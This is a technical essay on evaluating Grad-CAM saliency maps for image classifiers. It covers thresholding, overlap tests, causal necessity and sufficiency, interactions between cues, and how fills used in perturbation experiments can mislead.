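A third option, best avoided, is to threshold the coloured picture. *Exploring Histological Similarities Across Cancers From a Deep Learning Perspective* selected the green areas of Grad-CAM heatmaps of tissue by hue, because green stood for high values in its pictures. In the popular rainbow palette jet, green marks middling values and red the highest, so the same code would select the wrong areas of a heatmap drawn in jet.

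### Soft masks

The formula that combines an image with its perturbed copy also works when the mask $m$ takes values between 0 and 1. A pixel with a mask value of 0.3 becomes 30% perturbed copy and 70% original. A graded mask like this avoids an arbitrary cutoff and hard edges, and some image generators accept one too.

A soft mask still depends on how the map is normalised, and its small values can add up to a substantial share of the total weight. The values in the example sum to 5.6, the same total weight as 5.6 fully perturbed cells. The forty cells below 0.1 contribute 2.0 of that, over a third, and are scattered across the image.

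Blending also doesn't remove evidence in proportion to the mask value. Mixing a photograph half and half with grey halves its contrast, but the stripes of a tiger remain perfectly visible, and the network may respond to them almost as before. A small effect from a soft mask can therefore mean that the region didn't matter or that too much of it survived. A compromise is to pass the map through a steep S-shaped curve,

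$$m = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(L - t)/s}}$$

where $L$ is the normalised map, $t$ is the threshold and $s$ sets the width of the transition. With a small $s$ nearly all pixels end up close to 0 or 1, and only a narrow border is graded. But this brings the threshold back.

Graded values cause less trouble when the aim is to describe a map rather than perturb the image. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* measures the fraction of a Grad-CAM map's total value that falls on the object, without thresholding the map. Kibria and Lafond (2026), in *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification*, measure the fraction that falls on the background.

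### How studies chose their thresholds

Many thresholds come from studies that use class activation maps to draw boxes around objects. Choe and colleagues list how six such methods set their thresholds. The original CAM used 20% of the map's maximum, and a later method used 15%. Another searched over a grid of values, and one paper didn't discuss its threshold. Some of the studies had tuned their settings on the test images.

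These differences were large enough to look like progress. Reported localisation accuracy on a collection of bird photographs had risen from 49.4% for CAM to 62.3% for a later method. When Choe and colleagues gave every method its own best threshold and the same images for tuning its other settings, the five newer methods scored 0.5 to 3.7 points below CAM, averaged over three networks and three image collections. The conference version of their paper, *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (2020), describes the best thresholds as "vastly different" across data and architectures, so a value that worked in one paper is a poor default for another network.

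*F-CAM* (2021) attributes this sensitivity to the distribution of the map's values. Most pixels of a CAM map are close to zero, particularly when the object is small, so the best threshold is often very low, and changing it slightly moves many pixels into or out of the mask. The five cells at 0.2 in the example behave the same way.

The accuracy lost to a poorly chosen threshold depends on the images used to choose it. In *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024), CAM produced a good box on 70.4% of bird photographs when the threshold came from the test images themselves, and on 69.5% when it came from separate images with correct boxes. With boxes guessed by an automatic method, the figure fell from 69.9% to 28.0%. Two other ways of guessing the boxes caused almost no loss.

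Draelos and Carin took the most generous approach when they measured how well Grad-CAM and HiResCAM outline objects. They tried 49 thresholds from 0.02 to 0.98 and chose the best one separately for each method, class and network, which made 80 choices. This is fair to both methods, since a single threshold could have favoured one of them, but it makes the overlaps of around 30% best cases. Someone who applies one threshold to every class should expect lower overlap. Tuning the threshold this way also requires outlines of the objects, which would steer a perturbation mask towards the object even if the network had relied on other parts of the image.

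In *MetaCAM*, Kaczmarek, Miguel and colleagues (2023) instead tuned the threshold using the network's responses. They kept the top $k$% of each map and scored it by how much more the network's confidence depended on the highest-ranked pixels than on the lowest-ranked. On one photograph of a cat and a dog, most methods scored best with $k$ between 10 and 30. Across other images, classes and networks, they found no range that always worked, and some images had no clear best value. Their procedure picks the highest-scoring threshold for each image and then reports that score, so some improvement is guaranteed. Adding a map of random noise to a combination of maps raised its score from 0.295 to 0.314 and lowered the best $k$ from 19 to 15. A small gain after such tuning is therefore weak evidence that the mask has become more accurate.

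Keeping a fixed share of each map's pixels is a sensible way to compare two models. In *Anatomy of a Failure* (2026), Oh, Kwark and colleagues trained ResNet-50 classifiers to detect tumours in prostate tissue, some on ordinary stained slides and others on infrared images of the same tissue. They computed maps with Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, and kept the top 1% to 10% of pixels in each. A map scored 1 if any selected pixel touched the tumour and 0 otherwise. The infrared models scored lower.

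The masks covered the same area for both kinds of model, so a more spread-out map gained no advantage. The absolute scores mean less, because a larger mask can raise a score from 0 to 1 but never lower it, and a pixel chosen at random has a 50 per cent chance of touching a tumour that fills half the image. The smallest masks are also probably finer than the map. One per cent of a 256-by-256 image is 655 pixels, while a single cell of the last stage of a ResNet-50 covers 1,024.

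Reporting results at a range of thresholds, as Oh and colleagues did, shows whether a conclusion depends on the choice of threshold. Kibria and Lafond go further with their vision transformers, masking patches at every fifth percentile from 0 to 100 and summarising the whole curve. *CNN Explainability with Multivector Tucker Saliency Maps for Self-Supervised Models* (2024) varies the threshold from 0.4 to 0.9 and finds that its own methods outline objects better than an older method for every network tested. It excludes lower thresholds as irrelevant to outlining objects, but the 15% and 20% rules both fall in that lower range.

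### Why overlap with an object is the wrong test

Most of these thresholds were judged by how closely the mask matched an outline or box drawn by a person. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area two regions share divided by the area they cover together. Some studies also use IoU to evaluate the explanation itself. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a mean IoU of 0.72 between Grad-CAM regions and radiologists' outlines on 912 scans. A heatmap that covers the tumour can help a radiologist find it, but the outline marks where the tumour is, and the classifier may have relied on something else.

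Draelos and Carin point out that a fair test would need an outline of the regions the model used, and that if people could draw one, nobody would need an explanation method. Overlap with the object can replace that outline only if the model always uses the whole object and nothing else. Explanation methods exist largely because models often use only part of the object, or something outside it.

Choe and colleagues prove a related result. Suppose that a map gives each patch of an image the exact probability that the picture shows a duck, judging by that patch alone. A threshold can separate the duck from its surroundings only if every patch of duck scores at least as high as every patch of background. The condition for a duck's feet and the water around it is

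$$\frac{p(\text{duck} \mid \text{feet})}{p(\text{duck} \mid \text{water})} \ge 1$$

If water makes a duck 60% likely and feet make it 40% likely, any threshold low enough to include the feet in the mask also includes the water. No threshold outlines the duck exactly, even though the map represents the evidence perfectly. Changing the map to fit the duck better would make it a less accurate record of the evidence.

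A map that has nothing to do with the network can also get a fairly high overlap. Choe and colleagues tested a blob in the centre of every image, which scored 48.9% for boxes on ImageNet, compared with an average of 62.4% for CAM, because photographers tend to put the subject in the middle. Large masks have a similar advantage. Two unrelated masks that each cover half of an image have an IoU of about one third by chance.

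A low overlap is just as hard to interpret. *Bridging visual saliency and large language models for explainable deep learning* (2026) thresholded Grad-CAM maps of brain scans and obtained a mean IoU of 0.157 with the true tumour outlines. It attributes most of the mismatch to the coarseness of the maps, which is plausible. If a tumour 16 pixels wide lies inside a 32-pixel tile, a mask of exactly that tile has an IoU of only 0.25. But a badly placed threshold or a network that relied on other tissue would also lower the score.

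Draelos and Carin allow overlap as a test of the model if a proof guarantees the map. Low overlap then suggests that the model relies on the background, which is what they conclude about their own two networks. For ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0, the guarantee covers only cells, so low overlap is a reason to perturb the background but does not yet prove that the model uses it.

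## What it means for a region to contribute causally

The causal contribution of a region is the change in a network's output when someone makes a specified change to that region and leaves the rest of the image alone. The last step of the perturbation pipeline measures it as $\Delta_c$, the class score before the change minus the score after it. Wang and Lu count a cue as evidence for a class if removing it lowers the class score, even if the predicted label stays the same.

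A trained network gives the same output every time for the same pixels, so if an experimenter edits a region of an image and the output changes, the edit caused the change. But an edit can do more than remove what was there. Painting a grey square over a dog's face removes the face and also adds a square, and the experiment measures the combined effect. A complete causal statement therefore names the image, the region, the fill and the output, as in "replacing the face with grey lowers the 'boxer' score by 3 in this photograph".

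### Gradients, cell values and causes in the world

A region's causal contribution is the effect of altering it by a definite amount, so it agrees with a gradient only where the score responds linearly. It also differs from the value of a cell in the Grad-CAM map, which in ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0 is the effect of zeroing that cell rather than changing pixels.

Sarpong and Commey (2026) make a similar distinction in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods that divide a prediction among its inputs. Attribution assigns each feature a share of the credit for the prediction relative to some reference, while a causal feature effect is the response to an outside intervention on the feature. They classify all gradient-based methods as attribution and call confusing attribution with causal effect a major source of misinterpretation where the stakes are high.

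Causing the prediction is also distinct from causing the true label. In *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025) point out that the input always causes the model's prediction but rarely causes the attribute that the model predicts. A tumour causes a bright patch on a scan, and the patch causes the classifier's output. Painting over the patch may change the output to "healthy", but the patient still has the tumour. A hospital's stamp in the corner of the scan may make a large causal contribution to the prediction even though it has no medical connection with the disease.

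### Necessary and sufficient regions

Two yes-or-no versions of the question concern the predicted label. A region is necessary if replacing it changes the label, and sufficient if the label survives when everything outside it is replaced. With $x$ as the image, $m$ as the mask of the region, $p(x)$ as the fill and $f$ as the predicted label, the conditions are

$$\text{necessary: } f\big(m \odot p(x) + (1-m) \odot x\big) \neq f(x)$$

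$$\text{sufficient: } f\big(m \odot x + (1-m) \odot p(x)\big) = f(x)$$

The whole image is always sufficient, so calling a region sufficient is informative only if the region is small. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, therefore require that no smaller part of the region is sufficient. They also note that the smallest sufficient region is empty if the network gives the original label to a completely masked image. Running the network once on the masked image shows whether this happens.

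Kelly and Chockler show that a sufficient region can stop being sufficient when more of the photograph is visible around it. In one photograph, a small set of pixels was enough for a ResNet-50 to output "ladybug". Uncovering at most 20 more pixels changed the output to a young newt, although the network correctly labelled the full photograph as a ladybug.

In a real classifier, adding pixels to a sufficient region can change the label. A necessary region and a sufficient region can therefore lie in separate parts of the picture, so finding one does not narrow the search for the other. If such additions never changed the label, every necessary region would have to overlap every sufficient one, because covering a region that left a sufficient one untouched couldn't change the label.

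Bjøru and colleagues use another sense of sufficiency, the "probability of sufficiency", which is the probability that adding the cue would produce the outcome in a case where both were absent. For a photograph, testing this means pasting the cue into a picture that lacks it. A cue might pass this test and fail the covering test, or the reverse, because its surroundings differ between the two.

### Two cues and three ways to combine them

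Suppose region A holds a cue of strength $a = 1$, region B holds a cue of strength $b = 1$, nothing else in the image matters, and the class score is 5. Three formulas could give this score. The network might add the cues, it might need only one of them (recognising a dog by its face or its body, with no gain from seeing both), or it might need both together (wheels count only alongside a bicycle frame).

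| Class score | Both cues present | A removed | B removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.5a + 2.5b$ | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| $5\max(a, b)$ | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| $5\min(a, b)$ | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing one cue lowers the score by 2.5 under the sum, by nothing under the maximum and by 5 under the minimum. Removing both lowers it by 5 in every case. A map that gives each region a credit of 2.5 is consistent with all three formulas, so it doesn't show which one the network uses.

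A better way of sharing the credit wouldn't help. Sarpong and Commey list requirements that attribution methods may satisfy, among them completeness (the credits add up to the score minus the reference score) and symmetry (interchangeable features get equal credit). The two cues are interchangeable under each formula, so any method that meets both requirements must give each cue 2.5 under every formula. The Shapley value, which averages what a feature adds over every order of adding the features, gives each cue this credit.

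The usual perturbation test fails to separate the formulas too. If both regions are bright, a thresholded mask covers both, and altering everything inside it lowers the score by 5 each time. One has to perturb the regions separately as well as together. The interaction between them is

$$I = \Delta_c(A \text{ and } B) - \Delta_c(A) - \Delta_c(B)$$

which is 0 for the sum, 5 for the maximum and −5 for the minimum. A positive value means the cues can stand in for each other, and a negative one means they depend on each other. This takes four runs of the network for two regions, counting the run on the original image. For ten regions, trying every combination would take 1,024.

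Whether a cue is necessary or sufficient also depends on the scores of competing classes. Suppose the strongest competitor scores 3, so the class wins only if it scores above 3. Under the maximum, either cue is sufficient and neither is necessary. Under the minimum, both are necessary and neither is sufficient. The sum behaves like the minimum here, because one cue alone gives only 2.5. If the strongest competitor scored 2, one cue would be enough, and the sum would behave like the maximum. A stronger competitor can therefore make a region necessary without changing what the region adds to the class score.

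When cues are unequal, a gradient can badly misstate how much a region contributes. With $a = 1$, $b = 0.9$ and the maximum formula, the slope is 5 for the first cue and 0 for the second, so slope times strength attributes the entire score of 5 to region A. But removing A lowers the score by only 0.5, to 4.5, because the maximum then comes from B.

### Where the interaction happens

ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0 add up their final cells, which might seem to favour the sum. But the cues can combine in earlier layers. A ReLU is all that a network needs to compute a maximum or a minimum:

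$$\max(a,b) = a + \mathrm{ReLU}(b - a), \qquad \min(a,b) = a - \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b)$$

Receptive fields at the last stage are so wide that two cells there can both depend on both cues. Suppose one cell lies over region A and another over region B, and each contributes 2.5 to the class score. In a network that adds the cues, the first cell could hold $2.5a$ and the second $2.5b$. In a network that takes the maximum, both cells could hold $2.5\max(a,b)$, and in one that takes the minimum, $2.5\min(a,b)$.

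The signed Grad-CAM map is the same in all three networks, with 2.5 in each of the two cells, and its values sum exactly to the class score. Zeroing either cell lowers the score by 2.5 in all three. Painting over region A lowers it by 2.5 in one network, 0 in another and 5 in the third. The map is right about the cells each time, and the effects of painting differ only because the cells get their values in different ways. The evidence lock-in that Wang and Lu measured suggests that such mixing between regions is common.

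### Which output to measure

A region can contribute to a class's score without affecting the choice between that class and its closest rival, because it can raise both scores equally. Suppose two classes have scores of 10 and 8, and covering an animal's fur lowers both by 3. The first class's score falls to 7, but the gap is still 2 and the probability of the first class is still 0.88.

In *CASE*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) tested how often class activation maps mark such shared evidence. For each photograph, they computed maps for the network's top two classes, kept the top 5% of pixels in each, and measured the overlap. They then tested whether the median overlap was below 50%. On ImageNet photographs that the networks had classified correctly, Grad-CAM failed this lenient test on ResNet-50 ($p$ = 1), VGG-19 ($p$ = 1) and ConvNeXt ($p$ = 0.87). In a one-sided test, a $p$-value near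 1 means the overlaps were mostly above 50%.

Williamson and colleagues treat it as a failure of the maps when those for a network's first and second choices highlight the same places. That seems too harsh for a network like ResNet-50, which ends in average pooling and one linear layer. The two choices are often similar things, such as two breeds of dog, and the same fur and ears may well support both. The maps of their class scores should then highlight the same places, but it would be a mistake to read either map as showing why the network preferred one breed to the other.

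Grad-CAM passed on DenseNet-201 when computed at the last convolution, but failed at the same network's final normalisation layer. The paper attributes the pass to sparse, selective features, because fewer than 20 channels were active at that convolution on average, compared with several hundred in the other networks. However, that convolution has only 32 channels, and DenseNet joins them to 1,888 others before it classifies the image. The map therefore leaves out most of the features used for classification, so its low overlap is weak support for computing Grad-CAM at a network's last convolution.

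Their own method, CASE, removes what a class shares with its competitors. It picks the three classes that the network most often confuses with the target class $u$, averages their gradients at the target layer to get $\bar\gamma$, and subtracts from the target's gradient $\gamma_u$ the part that points in the same direction:

$$\gamma_u^{\perp} = \gamma_u - \lambda \bar\gamma, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\langle \gamma_u, \bar\gamma \rangle}{\lVert \bar\gamma \rVert^2 + \epsilon}$$

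The angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the products, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The rest of the calculation resembles Grad-CAM. With $\lambda$ held fixed, $\gamma_u^{\perp}$ is the gradient of the target's score minus $\lambda$ times the average score of the three competitors. CASE therefore explains a different output from Grad-CAM. That output is the difference between two class scores only if there is one competitor and $\lambda$ is 1.

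CASE passed the overlap test on all four networks. But when Williamson and colleagues removed the 5% of pixels that CASE ranked highest, the network's confidence fell about as much as it did with Grad-CAM's top 5%. On ResNet-50, the average falls were 0.141 for CASE and 0.136 for Grad-CAM, a difference that was not statistically significant. On VGG-19, removing LayerCAM's top pixels lowered confidence more than removing CASE's, by 0.154 against 0.132. Williamson and colleagues explain that removing the regions that distinguish a class does not always lower confidence the most. Removing evidence that two similar classes share can let a third class overtake both.

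To explain why the network chose one class over another, an experimenter should therefore measure the change in the difference between the two classes' scores, and use the difference between their signed maps to choose where to perturb. Drawing a mask from a single class's map and judging it by whether the label flips confuses what affects that class's score with what makes the network choose it over another class.

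### Explanations defined by intervention

Some methods build the intervention into the definition of an explanation. Kelly and Chockler search for regions that meet the conditions for necessity and sufficiency. *DD-CAM* (Khadka, Kacker and colleagues, 2026) looks for a small set of feature maps that preserves the label. *Cascading Class Activation Mapping* (Choi, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes CasCAM, which suppresses the strongest cue to see what comes next. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (Formby, Wang and Smith, 2026) trains a network to hide part of each image before classifying it. These methods intervene on different things and use different fills, so their results support different conclusions.

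| Method | What it alters | Fill | What the result establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete causal explanations | Pixels | Zero | The region alone keeps the label, and removing it changes the label |
| DD-CAM | Whole feature maps | Zero activation | The chosen feature maps alone keep the label |
| CasCAM | Training images, and so the network | Dimming in proportion to the map | What a retrained network uses once the cue is weaker |
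| Noise masks | Pixels, in a network trained with the masks | Noise with the image's mean and spread | The masked image was enough for the masked prediction |

#### Complete explanations

Kelly and Chockler call a region complete if it is both sufficient and necessary and no smaller part of it is both. Their definitions come from the theory of actual causality, which concerns what caused a particular event. In this theory, a set of features is a cause if changing all of them would have changed the outcome, possibly with some other features held at their actual values, and no smaller part of the set meets this condition. Under the maximum formula, only the two cues together are a cause in this sense, but by convention each part of a cause is also called a cause. Under the minimum formula, each cue is a cause by itself. Both cues therefore count as causes in both networks, even though removing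 just one has no effect on the first network's output and eliminates the second's, so we can't predict the effect of perturbing a cue just from knowing that it is a cause.

Finding exact explanations of these kinds is intractable in general (the decision problems are co-NP-complete), so Kelly and Chockler approximate them. Their tool, ReX, ranks the pixels by an estimate of causal responsibility, then adds them in that order to a blank image while deleting them from the original. It stops when the model assigns the right label to the first image with enough confidence and no longer assigns it to the second. The resulting region passes both tests with missing pixels set to zero, but a smaller one may exist. The search takes about 6 seconds per image on a ResNet-50.

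A photograph of a washbasin shows why the confidence requirement matters. The network classified the full image as "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.6. A very small region was sufficient for the same label, but with a confidence of only 0.04, which can be enough to win among 1,000 classes. A complete region reached 0.757, and with that region removed, the network classified the image as "toilet seat". Matching the original confidence took 82% of the image, because the additional pixels had to lower the confidence from 0.757. The network also classified those additional pixels as "washbasin" when given them alone.

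The same search can use any ranking of pixels, including a Grad-CAM map. With Grad-CAM's ranking on ResNet-50, the search uncovered an average of about 2,561 pixels, or 5% of a 224 by 224 image, before it reached a sufficient region. With ReX's own ranking, the average over three networks was 2,173. Grad-CAM was therefore a good guide to sufficient regions on ResNet-50, at least with a fill of zero. On Swin-T, a vision transformer, the search with Grad-CAM's ranking had to uncover an average of 30,465 pixels, or 61% of the image, before the label returned.

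#### Minimal sets of feature maps

DD-CAM is based on delta debugging, which programmers use to find the smallest part of an input that still crashes a program. It divides the feature maps of the last layer into groups, sets one group to zero, and discards the group if the label doesn't change. When it can't discard any group, it tries smaller ones, down to single feature maps. The search ends when removing any single remaining feature map would change the label. The remaining set may not be the smallest possible, since removing two maps at once might still preserve the label.

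Khadka and colleagues take a shortcut for ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B0, whose feature maps contribute to the scores additively. They test each feature map only once and state that the guarantee still holds, but it can fail when some feature maps count against the class. Suppose three feature maps add 1, 1 and −1.5 to the lead over the only rival, for a total lead of 0.5. Removing either of the first two would lose the lead, so the search keeps both. It then discards the third, which raises the lead to 2. Either of the remaining two would now be enough alone, but the search has already tested both, so it would need a second pass to remove one.

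The set consists of feature maps that each cover the whole grid, so the set doesn't identify a region of the photograph. To draw a heatmap, DD-CAM weights each chosen feature map by how far the class score falls without it, adds the weighted maps and enlarges the result. The label-preserving test doesn't cover this last step. On networks with a linear ending, the improvement over Grad-CAM was small. When each method's heatmap masked the image, average confidence fell by 0.139 with DD-CAM and 0.153 with Grad-CAM, and DD-CAM took 1.5 seconds, compared with 0.02 seconds for Grad-CAM. On vision transformers, confidence fell by 0.083 with DD-CAM and 0.785 with Grad-CAM.

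DD-CAM returns one minimal set of feature maps that preserves the label, but several such sets may exist. If either of two feature maps would be enough to preserve the label, the heatmap shows the one the search kept and omits the other. An unmarked area may therefore contain evidence that would have preserved the label just as well.

#### Secondary cues

Choi and colleagues designed CasCAM to find such backup evidence. They took photographs of cats and dogs and inserted the word "Cat" or "Dog" into each, so that a network could classify the picture by reading the label. Most standard methods, Grad-CAM among them, then highlighted the word in their example pictures. CasCAM multiplies each pixel by

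$$e^{-\theta M}$$

where $M$ is the normalised map and $\theta$ is usually 0.3, and stretches the result back to the full range of brightness. It trains a new network on the dimmed pictures, computes new maps and repeats, typically for five rounds. The final picture is a weighted average of the maps from all rounds.

With $\theta = 0.3$, even the brightest part of the map keeps 74% of its pixel values in one round, before the stretching, so the cue is weakened rather than removed. More importantly, the later maps come from newly trained networks. Suppose the original network's score were $5a$, with no use of the second cue. A new network trained on pictures without the first cue would use the second, and CasCAM would show both, as it would if the original score were $5\max(a,b)$. To find out whether the original network could fall back on the second cue, one has to weaken the first and rerun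 the same network without retraining.

CasCAM's main result has the same limit. In the pointing game, the brightest point of its map fell on the animal in 89% of pictures, compared with 42% for Grad-CAM. But if the original network used the word, a faithful map of that network should peak on the word, which the pointing game would count as a miss. CasCAM is better suited to finding what usable evidence a collection of images contains than to explaining the original network.

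#### Masks as part of the network

Formby and colleagues avoid the problem of explaining a separate network by putting the mask inside the classifier. One network produces a mask $M$, and a ResNet-18 classifies the masked image

$$x_{\text{masked}} = M \odot x + (1 - M) \odot N$$

where $N$ is random noise with the same mean and standard deviation as the image. The two networks train together, with a penalty that pushes most mask values towards 0 or 1 and limits how much of the image remains visible. Without that penalty, the masks came out almost uniformly white, because the classifier does best when it sees everything. On ImageNet the combined network reached 68.0% accuracy on masked images and 69.8% on unmasked ones, compared with 70.2% for an ordinary ResNet-18.

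The prediction for the masked image is computed only from that image, so the masked image is sufficient for it by construction. Formby and colleagues state that the masks do not characterise the decision completely. The region the mask keeps may also not be sufficient on its own, for two reasons. Mask values between 0 and 1 leave a faint trace of the pixels they are supposed to hide. And the network that produces the mask takes the whole photograph as input, so the mask's outline could carry information about what lies outside it.

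They suggest comparing the masked and unmasked predictions for each image. If the two disagree, something outside the visible region influenced the unmasked prediction. If they agree, the visible part was enough to reach that label, but the unmasked prediction may still have relied on other evidence that would also have been enough. The masks are also specific to one specially trained network, so they don't explain an already trained ResNet-18.

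### From a highlighted region to a claim about what the network learned

People often use saliency maps to support claims that go well beyond a change in one score. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined this practice in research on networks that learn to play video games by trial and error. Of the 90 papers they reviewed, 11 used saliency maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour, and these made 46 claims in total. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of what the agent had learned. Only three came with further experimental evidence, which for one of them was more saliency maps from other runs of the game.

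Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of intervention by what they change:

- A distortion changes pixels but nothing in the game, as when someone blurs part of the screen.
- A semantics-preserving intervention changes the state of the game and keeps the concept of interest intact, for example by mirroring the scene.
- A fat-hand intervention changes the intended thing and, by accident, other relevant things as well. Teleporting the player to a new position is their example.

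Blanking a region of a photograph usually distorts the image. It can show that the pixels mattered, but testing a claim about a concept requires moving or changing the concept. For example, if a network seems to classify cats by a printed word, one can move the word to another corner and check whether the network still predicts "cat" and whether the bright region moves with the word.

Atrey and colleagues applied this reasoning in three case studies on two Atari games. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, a tunnel through the wall was highly salient, which fits the popular claim that agents learn to aim for tunnels. They shifted the bricks and the tunnel sideways. If the claim were right, the saliency should have moved with the tunnel at about the same strength. Instead, it weakened when the tunnel moved left and grew when the tunnel moved right, so it depended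 heavily on the tunnel's position.

In Amidar, a game of walking through a maze while avoiding enemies, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure. Researchers reset the score, randomised it, froze it or made it count down. The agent's performance suffered to different degrees, while the saliency of the score changed over time almost as it had before. The correlations between the change in reward and the change in saliency were only 0.04 to 0.27. The map correctly highlighted the score as something that mattered to the agent, but the strength of the highlight did not indicate how much a given change would matter.

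The last study began with an impression from watching the maps, that enemies became more salient as they approached. Measurements over 1,000 frames showed little correlation between distance and saliency, which was enough to reject the claim without any intervention. Moving the enemies closer or farther away also had almost no effect on their saliency.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are exploratory tools that can suggest hypotheses about an agent but can't confirm them. Their evidence applies only partly to Grad-CAM. They studied game-playing agents and three other kinds of saliency map, and showing that an agent aims at tunnels takes far more evidence than showing that one region raised one class score. But two of the three kinds measured how blurring or masking part of the screen changed the output, and these interventions on pixels did not prevent wrong interpretations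 of what the pixels meant to the agent.

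## What replaces the region, and what to compare it with

A convolutional network needs a value at every pixel, so an experimenter can remove a region only by putting something else in its place, and the network responds to both the removal and the replacement. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out parts of a photograph of a flatworm and ran a ResNet-50 on the result. The network classified the image as "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which parts were missing. It was wrong even when they blacked out the least salient parts.

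### Colours, blur and noise

The simplest fill is a single colour, usually black, grey or the mean colour of the training images. Two programs that both "zero out" a region may fill it with different colours, because most classifiers subtract the mean colour from a photograph before processing it. Setting the region to zero before that step makes it black, while setting it to zero afterwards makes it mid-grey.

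A flat patch adds sharp borders, which activate filters that respond to edges. Its colour can also raise the score of another class. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2022) found that a ResNet-50 often predicted "black grouse" after a prairie grouse was blacked out.

The shape of the patch can also reveal the object. Balasubramanian and Feizi covered objects exactly along their outlines, then cut each mask into quarters and moved the quarters to opposite corners, which kept the area and colour but destroyed the silhouette. For sunglasses and obelisks, the results suggest that the network recognised the object from the mask's silhouette. Someone who saw that the label hadn't changed after masking might wrongly conclude that the network had relied on the surroundings. A mask made of 32-pixel squares reveals less of the outline, but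 it still has a shape.

Blurring the region avoids hard colours but leaves much of the evidence in place. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) took 1,000 photographs of birds, filled each bird's outline in four ways and classified the results with Inception-v3, another convolutional network.

| What fills the bird's outline | Photographs still classified correctly |
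|---|---|
| The original bird | 92.3% |
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Inpainting | 8.9% |
| Noise | 4.4% |

Inpainting fills the region with content that an image generator invents to match the surroundings. Even when whole photographs were blurred, a ResNet-50 still gave the original class an average confidence of 0.32, so a small effect from blurring a region is weak evidence that the region didn't matter.

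Low accuracy doesn't prove that the replacement removed the region's information and changed nothing else. Noise gave the lowest accuracy, although the bird's outline stays visible in the example. The noise also adds a fine texture that photographs rarely contain, which may have disturbed the network's response to the rest of the picture.

### Masking inside the network

Balasubramanian and Feizi tried to avoid a fill altogether. Their method, layer masking, carries the mask through the network along with the image:

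1. Before each convolution or pooling step, it sets the masked cells to zero and pads the border of the hole with averages of the neighbouring visible cells, so that no sharp edge appears.
2. It runs the layer as usual.
3. It marks an output cell as visible if at least one visible cell contributed to it.
4. At global average pooling, it averages only the visible cells.

The pixels under the mask then have no influence on the output. But the last step changes what the experiment measures. In ResNet-18, with $V$ as the set of visible cells, the class score becomes

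$$S_c = b_c + \frac{49}{|V|} \sum_{(i,j) \in V} G_{ij}^c$$

where $G_{ij}^c$ is a cell of the signed Grad-CAM map, recomputed with the mask in place. Suppose the cells add up to 5 and the nine masked ones held 0.9 of that. If the other 40 don't change, they add up to 4.1, and the rescaling brings this back to 5.02. Masking a region lowers the score only if its cells were above average, whereas zeroing the same cells in the ordinary network would lower it by 0.9.

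Removing a region is simpler with a vision transformer because nothing has to replace it. Jain and colleagues delete the tokens of the unwanted patches and run the network on the rest. Their transformer kept most of its original predictions even after losing large parts of the image. This method can't be used on ResNet-18 or EfficientNet-B0, which don't represent the image as tokens.

### How much damage a fill can do

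Balasubramanian and Feizi also measured how the fill changes the apparent importance of a region. They divided ImageNet photographs into 16-by-16-pixel squares, masked increasing numbers of squares, and plotted the share of predictions that stayed the same. The area under this curve would be 1 if no prediction changed, so a lower area means that masking changed more predictions.

| Network | Fill | Random squares | Most salient first | Least salient first |
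|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | black | 0.193 | 0.359 | 0.608 |
| ResNet-50 | grey | 0.253 | 0.393 | 0.648 |
| ResNet-50 | layer masking | 0.608 | 0.511 | 0.741 |
| MobileNet-v3 | black | 0.278 | 0.406 | 0.646 |
| MobileNet-v3 | grey | 0.633 | 0.576 | 0.779 |
| EfficientNet | black | 0.261 | 0.439 | 0.666 |
| EfficientNet | grey | 0.686 | 0.605 | 0.804 |
| EfficientNet | layer masking | 0.581 | 0.476 | 0.692 |

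The figures show how badly a fill can mislead, but they aren't a test of Grad-CAM because the saliency maps came from Salient ImageNet, a ready-made collection.

On MobileNet-v3, blacking out random squares did more damage (0.278) than blacking out the most salient ones first (0.406). Taken at face value, this would make the maps worse than chance. With grey squares, the order reversed (0.633 for random squares, 0.576 for salient ones). Balasubramanian and Feizi explain that random black squares are scattered and look like a maze or a crossword, while salient squares tend to lie together.

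The results depended heavily on whether a model had seen grey patches during training. The MobileNet and the EfficientNet had, which made grey a much milder fill for them than black. The plain ResNet-50 had not, and random squares did more damage to it than the regions Grad-CAM picked, even in grey. A ResNet-50 trained with grey patches gave the expected order with both colours.

The size and shape of the masked pieces also mattered. Balasubramanian and Feizi used the same plain ResNet-50 and the same black fill to mask irregular segments that followed the contents of the picture. The score was 0.415 when random segments were masked and 0.134 when the most salient ones were, which is the expected order by a wide margin.

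These networks and training recipes date from 2022 or earlier, and the exact numbers won't carry over to others. Researchers still use fixed colours, though. In their October 2026 study of vision transformers, Kibria and Lafond fill masked regions with the median colour of the training set, which they prefer to zeros because it makes the picture less unfamiliar to the network.

### Lost evidence or an unfamiliar picture

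The class score may fall after a perturbation because the region held evidence for the class, or because the altered picture is so unlike the training images that the network handles all of it badly. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A new ResNet-50 trained on pictures with the same damage reached 63.5%, so most of the evidence was still there but the original network couldn't use it.

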